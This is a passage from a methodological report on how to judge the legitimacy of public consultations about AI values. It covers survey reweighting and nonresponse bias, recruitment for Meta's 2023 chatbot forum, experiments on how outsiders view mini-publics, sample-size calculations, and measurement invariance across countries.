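A group that is present but small makes the estimate less precise. If 20 of 100 participants are non-users, each of them counts 2.5 times and each of the 80 users counts 0.625 times. The standard error rises from about 3.5 percentage points to about 5.7, because half of the estimate depends on 20 people.

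Reweighting also can't change who took part. Spada and Peixoto point out that researchers can weight survey answers, but that each member's vote counts equally in a mini-public's decision. The 75% is therefore an estimate of how the population would rate a process in which four fifths of the participants were chatbot users. If half had been non-users, the discussion might have produced different principles, and both users and non-users might have rated the process differently.

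### How trust in the organiser can defeat the correction

People who trust a company are probably more likely to accept its invitation and more likely to call its process fair. Suppose that 95% of people who trust the company would call the process fair, against 45% of people who don't, whether or not they use chatbots. The ratings in the example could then have come about like this:

| | Participants who trust the company | People in the population who trust it | Participants who call the process fair | Would call it fair if everyone took part |
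|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 90% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Non-users | 30% | 20% | 60% | 55% |

The participants' ratings are the same as before, so reweighting by chatbot use still gives 75%. But the correct figure is 65%, and a company that hadn't asked about trust couldn't notice the error.

Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, show that a missing trait causes bias only if it is related to both taking part and the answer. Only the part of the trait that the existing weights don't already account for matters. The size of the bias is

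$$\text{bias} = \rho \sqrt{\text{var}(Y) \cdot \text{var}(w) \cdot \frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

*Y* is the rating (1 for fair, 0 for not fair) and *w* is the weight. The ideal weights would also take trust into account. *R*² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that the company's weights miss, and ρ is the correlation between the error in the weights and the ratings. The company can calculate the variances of *Y* and *w* from its own data, and in the example they are 0.134 and 0.5625. Leaving out trust makes *R*² about 0.40 and ρ about 0.45, so the bias is 0.45 × √(0.134 × 0.5625 × 0.40/0.60), or about 10 percentage points.

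A real company wouldn't know *R*² or ρ, but it can work out how large they would have to be to overturn its conclusion. Hartman and Huang summarise this in a *robustness value*, the share of the variation in both the ideal weights and the answers that the error would have to explain. The value is 0.59 for lowering the 75% to 50%, but only 0.17 for lowering it to 70%. The company could therefore be fairly confident that most people would approve, but not that three quarters would. By comparison, the value was 0.11 for Joe Biden's lead in a 2020 Michigan poll and 0.01 for Donald Trump's in North Carolina.

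If the company has asked participants whether they trust it, the only unknown is how many people in the population do. After reweighting by chatbot use, 60% of participants in the example trust the company. The estimate falls by 5 points for every 10 points that trust in the population is below 60%. A short survey asking a random sample of the population the same question would supply the missing number.

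Errors of this type also occur in well-run surveys. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, studied a Norwegian survey about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. The national statistics agency invited a random sample of adults and could look up their employment in official records, even for people who hadn't answered. Reweighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status left substantial errors and made some worse. Among people offered the largest reward for answering, the estimated share who had lost their jobs was 2.1 points too high before reweighting and 4.6 points too high afterwards. No official record shows how people who declined would have rated a value-setting process, so an AI company could make the same mistake without finding out.

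A very unrepresentative sample can still give good estimates if researchers measure the right trait. Mercer's example is a survey of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election. 93% of them were male, but the estimates came close to the national result. The researchers knew which party each user identified with, and they knew from a 2008 exit poll how common each affiliation was among voters. Mercer advises that "demographics are probably not enough". For ratings of an AI company's process, the equivalents of party affiliation are probably trust in the company, chatbot use and general attitudes to AI.

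### Recruitment for Meta's 2023 forum

Chang and colleagues published unusually complete recruitment figures for Meta's deliberative poll on chatbots:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested in taking part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
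| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Controls who completed both surveys | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

Two thirds of the people interviewed were not interested, and 9.5% eventually took part. That figure overstates participation among the general public, since all the interviewees had already joined YouGov's opt-in panel. (The paper's text gives 3,897 interviews for Spain, but only 3,987 fits the total.)

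Chang and colleagues nonetheless describe the results as "generalizable to the general population of each country", on the grounds that YouGov weighted the samples to match each population on age, gender and education, and in the United States also on race. In Germany the organisers had no data on education after secondary school. The claim holds only if, among people of the same age, gender and education, those who spent a weekend discussing chatbots had the same opinions as those who didn't.

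Chatbot use is a good test of this. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Americans' use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024), which used a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, reported that 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 23% by February 2024. The forum's question was broader, which may account for part of the gap. But by February 2024 only 43% of adults under 30 and 37% of adults with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT, so an unusually young or educated sample would not explain the forum's figure. The participants were almost certainly more interested in chatbots than other people of their age and education.

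The high share of chatbot users among participants probably affected the results. American participants who had used chatbots were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than those who hadn't to favour letting people use them however they like, including for romantic relationships. If the gap was 25 points and the correct share of users was 23% rather than the forum's 59.5%, the forum overstated support before the discussions by about (0.595 − 0.23) × 25 = 9 points. Participants' ratings of the event could also be too high if chatbot users enjoyed it more.

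Chang and colleagues used a different check, comparing participants' opinions before the event with those of the control group. They found significant differences on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain, one in the United States and 13 in Germany. With 36 proposals, chance alone would produce about two. Most of the differences in Germany were small. The largest was 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, on the proposal about romantic relationships, which participants opposed more strongly than the control group did.

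Everyone in the control group had also said they were interested in taking part, so this check can't show how participants differed from the 10,868 interviewees who weren't interested. Those interviewees answered a baseline survey, and comparing their answers with the participants' would be a much better test. Without that comparison, the forum is good evidence about interested members of an opt-in panel but weak evidence about four national populations.

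### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator can set limits on the answer without assuming anything about the people who stayed away. If a share *r* of the people invited took part and a share *p* of those approved, approval among everyone invited must lie between

$$r p \quad \text{and} \quad r p + (1 - r)$$

The lower limit applies if none of the absentees would have approved, and the upper limit if all of them would have. Suppose 90% of the forum's participants had approved of the process (an invented figure, since the organisers didn't ask). That would be about 1,390 of the 3,974 people invited, for a lower limit of 35%. Adding all 2,429 absentees gives an upper limit of 96%. For the 16,344 people interviewed, the limits would be 9% and 99%.

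The gap between the limits always equals the share of invited people who stayed away, whatever proportion of participants approve. At the forum's turnout, even unanimous approval among participants would guarantee approval from only 39% of those invited. If 90% of participants approved, turnout would have to reach 56% to guarantee a majority of those invited. Dutz and colleagues found similarly wide limits in the Norwegian survey, where the share of people employed before the lockdown could have been anywhere from 30% to 83% and was actually 57%.

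Both extremes are implausible, as many absentees probably just had other plans that weekend. It is more useful to work out what share of the absentees would have had to approve for a particular claim to be true. In the invented case, the claim that most people invited would have approved is true if at least about 25% of the absentees would have. The claim that at least 80% would have approved is true only if about 74% of the absentees would have. Readers can then judge how believable each claim is.

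### Unequal turnout and the control group

The forum's control group is a fair comparison only if the people who stayed in each group were alike. Chang and colleagues don't explain how the organisers assigned people to the groups. Even random assignment wouldn't have guaranteed this likeness, because 38.9% of those invited to the forum took part, while 73.8% of the control group completed both surveys. Filling in a second questionnaire takes much less commitment than attending a weekend event, so the people who stayed in the two groups probably differed.

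Suppose that the 38.9% who would attend a weekend event would also complete the surveys if assigned to the control group. They would then make up 38.9/73.8 = 53% of the controls who finished, and less committed people would make up the other 47%. If 70% of the committed people and 50% of the others trust the company, 70% of the participants will trust it but only about 61% of the controls. The forum would appear to have raised trust by about 9 points even if it had no effect.

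To allow for this, Chang and colleagues compared how much each group's opinions had changed since the first survey. This removes any difference that existed at the start, but it doesn't rule out that committed people change their minds more readily.

A better approach is to send the final survey to everyone invited. The forum's organisers sent it only to those who attended, leaving out 2,429 invitees. With their answers, the researchers could have compared everyone invited with everyone in the control group, and random assignment would have made those two groups similar. Low response among the absentees would still be a problem, but the researchers could measure it.

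Researchers can also add a sample of people who never volunteered. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that compared the council's members with unselected volunteers and with a sample of the population. The gap between members and unselected volunteers reflects the effect of taking part, while the gap between volunteers and the population reflects who volunteers. The Meta forum had a group much like the unselected volunteers but reported no population sample.

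### Narrowing the bounds

The most direct way to learn how absentees would rate a process is to have some of them go through it. A company could pick 200 absentees at random and offer them a more convenient date, a shorter session or help with childcare. If 150 accept and 70% of them approve, approval among all absentees is between 52.5% (0.75 × 70, if none of those who decline would approve) and 77.5% (52.5 + 25, if all of them would), apart from sampling error. In the invented case, the limits for everyone invited would narrow from 35–96% to 67–82%. The shorter session would have to be similar enough to the original for the ratings to be comparable. Where follow-up isn't random, *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) gives a method for estimating population figures from respondents' data alone.

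Asking people why they declined or dropped out is cheaper. If half of the absentees cited a scheduling conflict, an evaluator might assume that they would have rated the process as participants did, and make no assumption about the rest. The limits would then be about 62% and 93%. This assumption is fairly generous, because people also say they are busy to avoid the rudeness of calling an event pointless.

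Researchers can vary the payment at random to test whether people who take part differ from those who don't. In the Norwegian survey, Dutz and colleagues offered some people no reward and others up to a 10% chance of a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation rose from 45.7% without a reward to about 51.6% with a 10% chance of the card, and the share of respondents who had applied for unemployment benefits rose from 7.5% to 10.4%. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, this rise is evidence that the reward attracted people unlike those who would have responded without it. Dutz and colleagues estimate that 32% of the people it attracted had applied for benefits.

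Paying everyone more would not have solved the problem. Before the lockdown, unpaid respondents had earned 18% more than the population, and those offered the best odds had earned 30% more. Dutz and colleagues think this is partly because there were two kinds of non-participant. Some saw the invitation and decided the reward was too small, while others never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so rewards and reminders changed the sample in different ways. An AI company should therefore record whether people opened the invitation and not treat an unread email as a refusal.

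The payment test works only if money affects who takes part but not how they answer. That is a reasonable assumption for a question about unemployment benefits, but people may rate a company's process higher if the company has just paid them well. A company could offer $50 to half of its invitees and $150 to the other half, then raise everyone's pay to $150 before they rate the process. Any difference in ratings between the two groups would then come mainly from who accepted, although the unexpected raise might also improve the first group's ratings.

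Finally, the company can repeat the process with a new sample, because ratings from a single event partly reflect chance, especially when the sample is small. The median mini-public in Spada and Peixoto's data has 40 members, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if everyone invited attends. Members also influence one another, and a skilled facilitator or one domineering speaker can change a whole group's opinion of the process. If 150 people talk in groups of 10, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as about 79 independent ratings (150/(1 + 9 × 0.1)).

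Spada and Peixoto recommend several independent mini-publics over one larger one, ideally formed by recruiting a large representative sample and dividing it at random. If five groups with different facilitators all give similar ratings, the result is unlikely to depend on who was in any one group. But if all five consist of people who trust the company enough to accept its invitation, the ratings will agree closely and all be too high.

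## Asking the wider public to judge the process

Outsiders know a process only from a description, so an organiser needs to ask them separately what they think of it. Even a perfect estimate of how everyone would have rated the process after taking part does not reveal this. The 100 randomly selected members of Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly, for example, gave it good reviews and made 56 recommendations. But *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies* (Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 1,777 other people were asked about five of the more ambitious recommendations, their average agreement was a little over 4 out of 10. Agreeing with an assembly's recommendations is different from rating the assembly, but a government that had only the members' reviews would not have expected this opposition.

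The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks outsiders are right to be wary. *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts* (Pow, van Dijk and Marien, 2020) summarises her argument. The members of a mini-public may resemble the population at first, but after hearing from experts and discussing the issue at length, they may hold opinions that most citizens don't share. Lafont calls it "blind deference" when outsiders accept the result anyway. Pow and colleagues reply that this trust needn't be blind, because outsiders can judge whether the members are people like them. Surveys can establish whether outsiders defer and what changes their minds, but not whether they ought to defer, which is a question of normative legitimacy.

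### Scenarios and conjoint experiments

The simplest method is the *vignette*, a short description of a process. Researchers vary one or two of its details at random, as in the EU budget experiment. A vignette can also include the outcome, so researchers can ask respondents what they want, describe a decision that goes against them, and measure whether they accept it (losers' consent). The main drawback is that each extra detail researchers vary multiplies the number of versions.

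A *conjoint experiment* varies many features at once. Goldberg (2021), in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, used one to ask 167 students in Stuttgart about citizens' forums. The features included:

- what happened to the forum's conclusions (four possibilities, from advice that officials could edit to a binding decision)
- whether members were chosen at random or volunteered
- whether there were 20, 100 or 500 of them
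- whether politicians also took part
- whether they met in person or online
- whether the final majority was clear or narrow.

These six features give 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 possible forums, but nobody has to rate them all. If forums with random selection average 6.2 out of 10 and forums of volunteers average 5.4, random selection raises the average rating by 0.8 points, because the other features vary at random and balance out across the two groups.

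That 0.8 is an average over all the other features, so it may not hold for a particular forum. Random selection might matter a great deal when a forum makes binding decisions and hardly at all when it gives advice. A conjoint experiment also shows respondents every feature side by side, while someone who reads a headline about an AI company's consultation may learn only one or two. Neither method measures how many people would hear about the process.

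Goldberg also warns that people asked about an unfamiliar institution may make up an opinion on the spot, so she gave the students arguments for and against the design features. This makes the answers better informed but less typical of the public. An evaluator who wants both kinds of answer could give the arguments to a random half of respondents.

### Who took part

Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* tested how outsiders react to an unrepresentative mini-public. In late 2022, 1,308 people in Ireland said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each then read one of six accounts in which the Irish parliament decided against their wishes. In one account, parliament acted alone. In the other five, a mini-public had first recommended the same decision, and the account described how closely its members matched the population.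 Some of these mini-publics had too many university graduates, and others had too many people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income.

The effects are measured relative to parliament acting alone. The scale evidently runs from 0 to 1, so 0.17 equals 1.7 points on a 10-point scale.

| Mini-public | Fairness of the procedure | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
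| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many opponents of the respondent's view | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many opponents of the respondent's view | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A representative mini-public raised both ratings by about 60% of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a few sentences of text. An imbalance of 5 points removed at least about half the gain, and including 20 points too many opponents removed all of it. Graduates reacted much as other people did, even though the imbalance favoured people like them.

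This is a harsh standard, because chance alone often produces an imbalance of 5 points. If half the population supports a policy and an organiser draws 100 people at random, the share of supporters will be off by at least 5 points more than a third of the time, even if everyone accepts the invitation.

However, Germann gave respondents exact figures, which outsiders rarely see. Ireland's 2016–2018 Citizens' Assembly had too many highly educated and middle-class members, but Germann notes that the Irish media hardly discussed this. An imbalance may do little harm to the public's opinion of an assembly until a critic publicises it.

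Real figures about the Luxembourg climate assembly had less effect. In mid-2022, before the assembly had made its recommendations, some of 2,250 survey respondents read a fact about its membership, such as that 80% of members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population. None of the six facts tested significantly changed respondents' average willingness to accept such an assembly's recommendations, although some of the imbalances reduced willingness among people who had been willing earlier in the year. Timing may explain the difference from Germann's results, since his respondents had just learned that they had lost and could blame a biased group for it.

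Pow and colleagues assessed composition by asking outsiders whether the members seemed like them. In March 2019, 49 people in Northern Ireland spent a day discussing whether it should remain in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. The researchers then described this event to 1,018 people who had not attended. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much the members were people like them, with similar experiences and background. The average was 6.1, compared with 2.5 for Northern Ireland's politicians on the same questions.

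Each extra point on this scale was associated with 0.65 points more support for citizens' assemblies in general and 0.57 points more willingness to accept this assembly's outcome. These are correlations, and the causation could be reversed, since people who already like citizens' assemblies may be more inclined to see the members as similar to themselves. Germann's experiment is better evidence that composition has an effect.

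The survey also suggests that respondents understood "like me" fairly broadly. On average, unionists rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, and nationalists rated including unionists at 7.9. Including politicians scored only 4.3. Respondents seem to have wanted ordinary people from both sides, with a slight preference for their own.

### Whether the recommendations count

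Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, used the same basic income question with another 1,309 people in Ireland, and again everyone lost. This time the researchers varied whether there was a mini-public, whether the final decision followed its recommendation, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision. The effects on scales from 0 to 10 were:

| Feature | Fairness of the procedure | Acceptance of the decision |
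|---|---|---|
| Mini-public, recommendation followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Mini-public, recommendation ignored | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum in place of a parliamentary decision | +1.49 | +1.17 |

In the Irish experiment, ignoring the mini-public roughly halved the gain in fairness and left no detectable gain in acceptance, though respondents did not rate the decision worse than if there had been no mini-public. But Germann cites a Belgian experiment by van Dijk and Lefevere in which ignoring the recommendations made people's opinion worse than if nobody had consulted citizens. An organiser should treat this backlash as a risk, particularly if it repeatedly ignores recommendations, which the Irish experiment did not test.

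The referendum had a larger effect than the mini-public even when the authorities followed the mini-public's advice. This may be because everyone can vote in a referendum, while almost no one takes part in a mini-public. For an AI company, this suggests that outsiders might be more impressed by a simple vote open to all users than by a long discussion among a few hundred of them, although the vote would probably be less well informed.

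The mini-public's benefits came from its effect on people with little trust in politicians. Among those who rated their trust at 6 or more out of 10, it made no detectable difference, even when its recommendation was followed. An average effect can therefore hide the difference between a group that cares a good deal and one that doesn't care at all.

Shortly after reading the text, 22% of respondents could not correctly say whether there had been a mini-public, and 40% could not recall the final decision. The study's results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything. But if so many people forget a short text within minutes, outsiders who see a news story about an AI consultation will probably remember very little of it.

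Outsiders may want their fellow citizens' advice to count, but they don't want it to be binding. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, ran the same conjoint experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland. In all three countries people quite liked mini-publics but were reluctant to let them make binding decisions or operate separately from existing institutions. They also wanted large groups and clear majorities. The Stuttgart students also preferred representative forums that only gave advice.

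These preferences are compatible with the Irish results. People can want parliament to be free to reject a recommendation and still think less of the process when it does. Goldberg and colleagues suggest another explanation, that asking whether authorities should take up recommendations prompts a reflexive yes. Respondents in a conjoint experiment choose among rules for the future, while those in the Irish experiment reacted to one decision they disliked. An evaluator should ask both kinds of question, since a company could cite whichever answer suits it.

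Goldberg and colleagues also found that people who had taken part in a mini-public were more open to giving such bodies power. They may have held this view before taking part. Either way, participants' answers would overstate how much authority the wider public wants a value-setting process to have.

### Liking the result and hearing that the process was fair

In the Luxembourg survey, what people thought of the recommendations mattered far more than what they thought of citizens' assemblies. Each extra point of agreement with the five recommendations, which included higher fuel taxes and lower speed limits, was associated with 0.88 points more acceptance of the government carrying them out. Opinions of assemblies made no significant difference overall, but people who disliked the recommendations were more willing to accept them if they thought well of assemblies.

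The figure of 0.88 probably exaggerates the influence of the outcome, because the two questions were nearly the same. People were asked how much they agreed with a proposal and how acceptable it would be for the authorities to implement it. The average answers to the two questions differed by no more than 0.3 points for each of the five proposals. The finding about people who disliked the proposals is more interesting, but it is also a correlation.

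Northern Ireland showed the opposite pattern. The 49 members had preferred to remain in the United Kingdom, yet respondents who agreed with them were not detectably more willing to accept the outcome than those who didn't. The most likely reason for this surprising result on such a divisive question is that the event was an academic exercise with no power to change anything, so the outcome would not affect those who disagreed with it. In Luxembourg, the government was considering taxes and speed limits. A rule for a chatbot that people already use is closer to the Luxembourg case.

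If the outcome is fixed, an organiser can still try to win outsiders over by telling them how fair the process was. *A Fair Process Matters* (Hirschl and Hudson) compared the effects of such a description and of taking part. In its larger experiment, people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia read a draft constitution and returned three weeks later to read a revised version. One group commented on the first draft. A second group did not comment, but before seeing the revision they read that tens of thousands of citizens had sent in suggestions, that staff had summarised them and that the drafters had considered them carefully. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. The revisions took no account of anyone's comments.

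Compared with the control group, support for the constitution on a scale from 1 to 10 changed as follows:

| | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Commented | +0.02 |
| Read about the fair process | +0.56 |
| Did both | +0.19 |

Only the 0.56 result was statistically significant. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that public participation is linked to support more through the appearance of a fair process than through the act of participating. If so, outsiders could be easier to persuade than participants.

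But the evidence for this is weak. The figures come from only 467 of the 1,299 people who returned, because the researchers excluded everyone who spent less than ten minutes on the second survey. The description of the fair process made that survey longer, so the cut-off may have kept different kinds of people in each group, which undermines the random assignment. When the researchers included everyone who returned and analysed each country separately, the description had no statistically significant effect at the 5% level in any country. The same description also did not raise support in their other experiment, in which 1,150 people in Switzerland, Ireland, Australia and the United Kingdom saw only five articles of a constitution.

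One detail does match the AI experiment by Fulay and colleagues, in which people who saw a display of others' views trusted the process more if they had not also given an interview. In both cases, people who had contributed something seemed less impressed by information about the process, perhaps because they could compare it with what had happened to their own contribution. Neither result is strong enough to rely on alone, but together they are a reason not to assume participants and outsiders will respond to the same message.

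### Which findings might apply to AI values

The findings on composition and follow-through are the most likely to carry over to AI. They depend on people suspecting that the organiser consulted the wrong people or never meant to listen, which makes as much sense for a chatbot as for a basic income. The sizes of the effects are less likely to carry over. Among the American participants in Meta's 2023 forum, chatbot users were overrepresented by roughly 36 points, well beyond the largest imbalance Germann tested. If outsiders knew this, they might have seen the forum as little or no more legitimate for having consulted the public.

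The biggest difference is the organiser, because Ireland's mini-publics advise an elected parliament rather than a company that nobody elected. In the Irish experiments, people who distrusted those in charge responded best, but the mini-public offered them an alternative to the politicians they distrusted. A company that recruits the participants, chooses the questions and processes the answers doesn't offer an alternative to itself, so people who distrust it may distrust the process too. None of the Irish experiments varied the organiser, so they can't show whether people who distrust an AI company would be more likely to welcome its process or distrust it.

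The public is also much harder to represent. A mini-public can resemble the population of Ireland, but OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries averaged about 53 people per country, and most countries had none. Someone in a country with no participants has an obvious reason to feel that nobody like them took part. But respondents in Northern Ireland cared most that members were ordinary people. If people see other ordinary people as like them, a teacher in Kenya might identify with a teacher in Brazil more than with an AI company's staff, which would be easy to test.

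### A study of outsiders for an AI process

The ratings from AI projects discussed so far came from participants. A survey asking outsiders to judge one of those processes may exist, but that question remains unchecked. The Irish experiments provide a good model for one. Respondents would first say whether a chatbot should, for example, write erotic fiction for adults. They would then read about an imagined public process on that question, with four features varied at random:

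| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The company adopts the rule the respondent wanted | The company adopts the opposite rule |
| Composition | Participants match the population in chatbot use | Regular chatbot users are overrepresented by 20 points |
| Organiser | The AI company runs the process | An independent body runs it and sends the company the results |
| Follow-through | The company does what participants recommended | The company overrules them |

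This makes 16 versions. A separate group would read that the company's staff wrote the rule without consulting anyone. Everyone would then give two scores from 0 to 10, one for the fairness of the procedure and one for their acceptance of the rule.

Including winners solves a problem with the Irish design. In that design, if parliament ignored the mini-public and the respondent lost, the mini-public must have agreed with the respondent. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of ignoring the mini-public from the effect of its agreement with the respondent. With winners in the study, the participants in the process sometimes agree with the respondent when the company follows them and sometimes when it overrules them. Researchers can then estimate both effects, provided that the effects of outcome, follow-through and agreement are additive.

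The number of people needed for each version of a feature is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fairness ratings in the experiment by Germann and colleagues had a standard deviation of 2.62. To detect half a point, the study needs 2 × 7.84 × 2.62² / 0.5², or about 430 people per version. Each feature splits the whole sample in half, so the same 860 people can test all four.

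That assumes everyone notices what they read. If 22% miss a feature, as in Ireland, and so react the same way to both versions of it, a true effect of 0.5 points shrinks to 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39. The study then needs about 710 people for each version of a feature, or 1,420 in total. Comparing the average of the 16 versions with a group that had no public process would take about 470 more people, for a total of about 1,900. The standard deviation comes from people who had all lost. Differences in outcome would add to the spread, so the analysis should adjust for them.

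Finding out whether one feature changes the effect of another takes many more people. Suppose the company wants to know whether an unbalanced sample does more harm when the company itself organises the process. To detect a half-point difference in that harm, the study would need about 5,700 people, four times the original 1,420. With 1,420, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more. If the company wants separate answers for several countries, it needs a full sample in each.

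Asking about imagined processes can show which features matter, but not how many people approve of a real one. To measure that, the researchers could also survey a random sample of the population, giving them a factual account of an actual process, such as Anthropic's public constitution. They should first ask whether respondents have heard of it, since an opinion formed during the survey may not last. A thousand answers would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, before allowing for people who decline the survey. The account's wording could strongly affect the answers, so the company and one of its critics should both approve it in advance. The researchers could also tell only half of the respondents that Anthropic screened out people who hadn't recently discussed or read about generative AI. The difference in approval between the two halves would estimate how much approval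 the process could lose if that fact became widely known.

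## Comparing ratings between countries and languages

Chatbots serve people in many countries, so developers often run similar processes in several of them and compare the ratings. If participants in one country rate a process 8 out of 10 and those in another rate it 7, the first group may think better of it. But they may also have answered a slightly different question, used the scale differently or compared the process with something worse.

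### Why an 8 can mean different things

Words for fairness and trust don't translate exactly between languages. Starke and Lünich's planned questionnaire had separate items on whether a procedure was "fair" and whether it was "just", but the usual Spanish word for both is *justo*. A Spanish version would have to repeat the item or use a less common word for one of them. Spanish also uses *confianza* for both trust and confidence. A Spanish speaker who reports *confianza* in an AI company may mean that its staff are honest or only that they are competent.

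People also use scales differently, and researchers call these habits *response styles*. Some people tend to choose the ends of the scale, some stay near the middle, and some agree with most statements. Suppose 80% of participants in each of two countries are satisfied and 20% are neutral. If the satisfied people choose 5 out of 5 in the first country and 4 in the second, the averages are 4.6 and 3.8, although opinions are the same. The percentage who choose 4 or 5 is 80% in both countries, so it is a better measure than the average here, but it is a worse one where people agree out of habit.

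School marks may affect how people interpret numerical ratings. In Spain, 8 out of 10 is a good mark but not a top one. German schools use a scale from 1 (best) to 6, so a German participant has no school mark of 8 to compare with.

Expectations also differ. Someone who has seen several citizens' assemblies may find a company's online vote perfunctory, while someone who has never been consulted by an institution may be impressed by it. Both ratings accurately report what these people think, but comparing such ratings doesn't show which of two processes was better run.

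The same procedure can work less well in some places. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which runs small video discussions without a human moderator. They warn that some people have no quiet room to join from or struggle with the technology, and they cite a trial in Nepal that used only audio. Low ratings from participants with poor connections could reflect a worse experience.

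### Translation and cognitive interviews

The cheapest check is to review the questionnaire's translation before collecting ratings. Two translators can work separately, then settle their differences with a third person. Many organisers also have someone translate the result back into English. This catches missing words and mistakes, but it can miss a change of meaning. For example, the Hindi phrase *prabhavit karna* can mean to impress as well as to influence. A translator might turn it back into "influence" without noticing that some respondents would read it as "impress".

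*Cognitive interviews* are better at finding such problems. A researcher asks perhaps ten people in each language to answer the questions, explain each question in their own words and say why they chose their answers. If several Hindi speakers say the organisers "influenced" them by being impressive, the item needs a different verb. The interviews should include people with little schooling, who may read a formal translation differently from the professionals who wrote it.

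Ten interviews can reveal a misunderstanding but not how much it changes the scores. To measure that, a company could randomly give bilingual participants the questionnaire in one language or the other. If 200 bilingual Indians average 7.9 in Hindi and another 200 average 7.3 in English, the language raises or lowers ratings by about 0.6 points among people like them. People who speak only Hindi might react differently, since bilingual Indians tend to have more education.

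### Measurement invariance

Once the answers are in, researchers can test for *measurement invariance*, the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in each group. The test treats every answer as partly a reflection of an underlying attitude that nobody can observe directly:

$$y = \tau + \lambda \eta + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is a person's answer to an item and η is their underlying attitude, such as how legitimate they think the process is. The loading λ is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero, and ε is random error.

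Suppose the loading is 1 in two countries, but the intercept is 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An average rating of 8 in both countries then corresponds to an attitude of 6 in the first (8 = 2 + 6) and 7.5 in the second (8 = 0.5 + 7.5), so people in the second country think better of the process.

Researchers test for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What must be equal in every country | What researchers can then compare |
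|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which attitude | Whether the concept has the same structure, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the attitude is related to other things, such as age or winning a vote |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Metric invariance can also be enough to compare changes. If each country's intercept stays the same before and after an event, subtracting the first score from the second removes the intercept. A company could then compare how much its process raised trust in two countries even if it couldn't compare the levels of trust.

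To run the test, researchers first fit a model in which loadings and intercepts can differ between countries. They then make the loadings equal, then the intercepts as well, and check how much worse the model fits each time. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is best. By convention, they reject the added constraint if the CFI falls by more than 0.01.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports this test for a scale of public support for military uses of AI in nine countries. The researchers tried treating support as one attitude and as two, with non-lethal uses separate:

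| | Fall in CFI with equal loadings | Fall in CFI with equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| One attitude | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| Two attitudes | 0.001 | 0.009 |

Metric invariance held whether the researchers modeled the ratings as one attitude or two, so they could compare what predicts support in different countries. Scalar invariance failed for the one-attitude model and only just held for the two-attitude model. The researchers advise caution in comparing the countries' averages, because some of the differences may come from the questionnaire.

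That scale measures support, which is not the same as trust or legitimacy, but a similar problem could affect other measures that combine several kinds of approval. If a company adds up answers about fairness, trust and endorsement, the total may not be comparable between countries even if some of its parts are.

Intercepts are unlikely to be exactly equal across dozens of countries. Researchers can instead use *alignment*, a method that estimates the countries' averages while keeping large differences in loadings and intercepts to as few items as possible. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applies alignment to a trust scale in 56 countries and regions, and cites a benchmark for the result based on *R*², the share of the variation in an item's intercepts that real differences in the attitude can explain. Complete invariance would give an *R*² of 1, but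 by this benchmark even 0.80 suggests that the scale is very unlikely to be approximately comparable.

Invariance tests have two limits that matter for AI projects. Researchers can't test a single question, because the tests compare how answers to several items relate to each other. The tests also can't detect a habit that raises all the answers equally. If everyone in one country adds half a point to every item out of politeness, the extra half point looks like a more favourable attitude. Reversed items such as "The process was unfair" help with habitual agreement but not with politeness, because a polite person would disagree with them.

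### Anchoring vignettes

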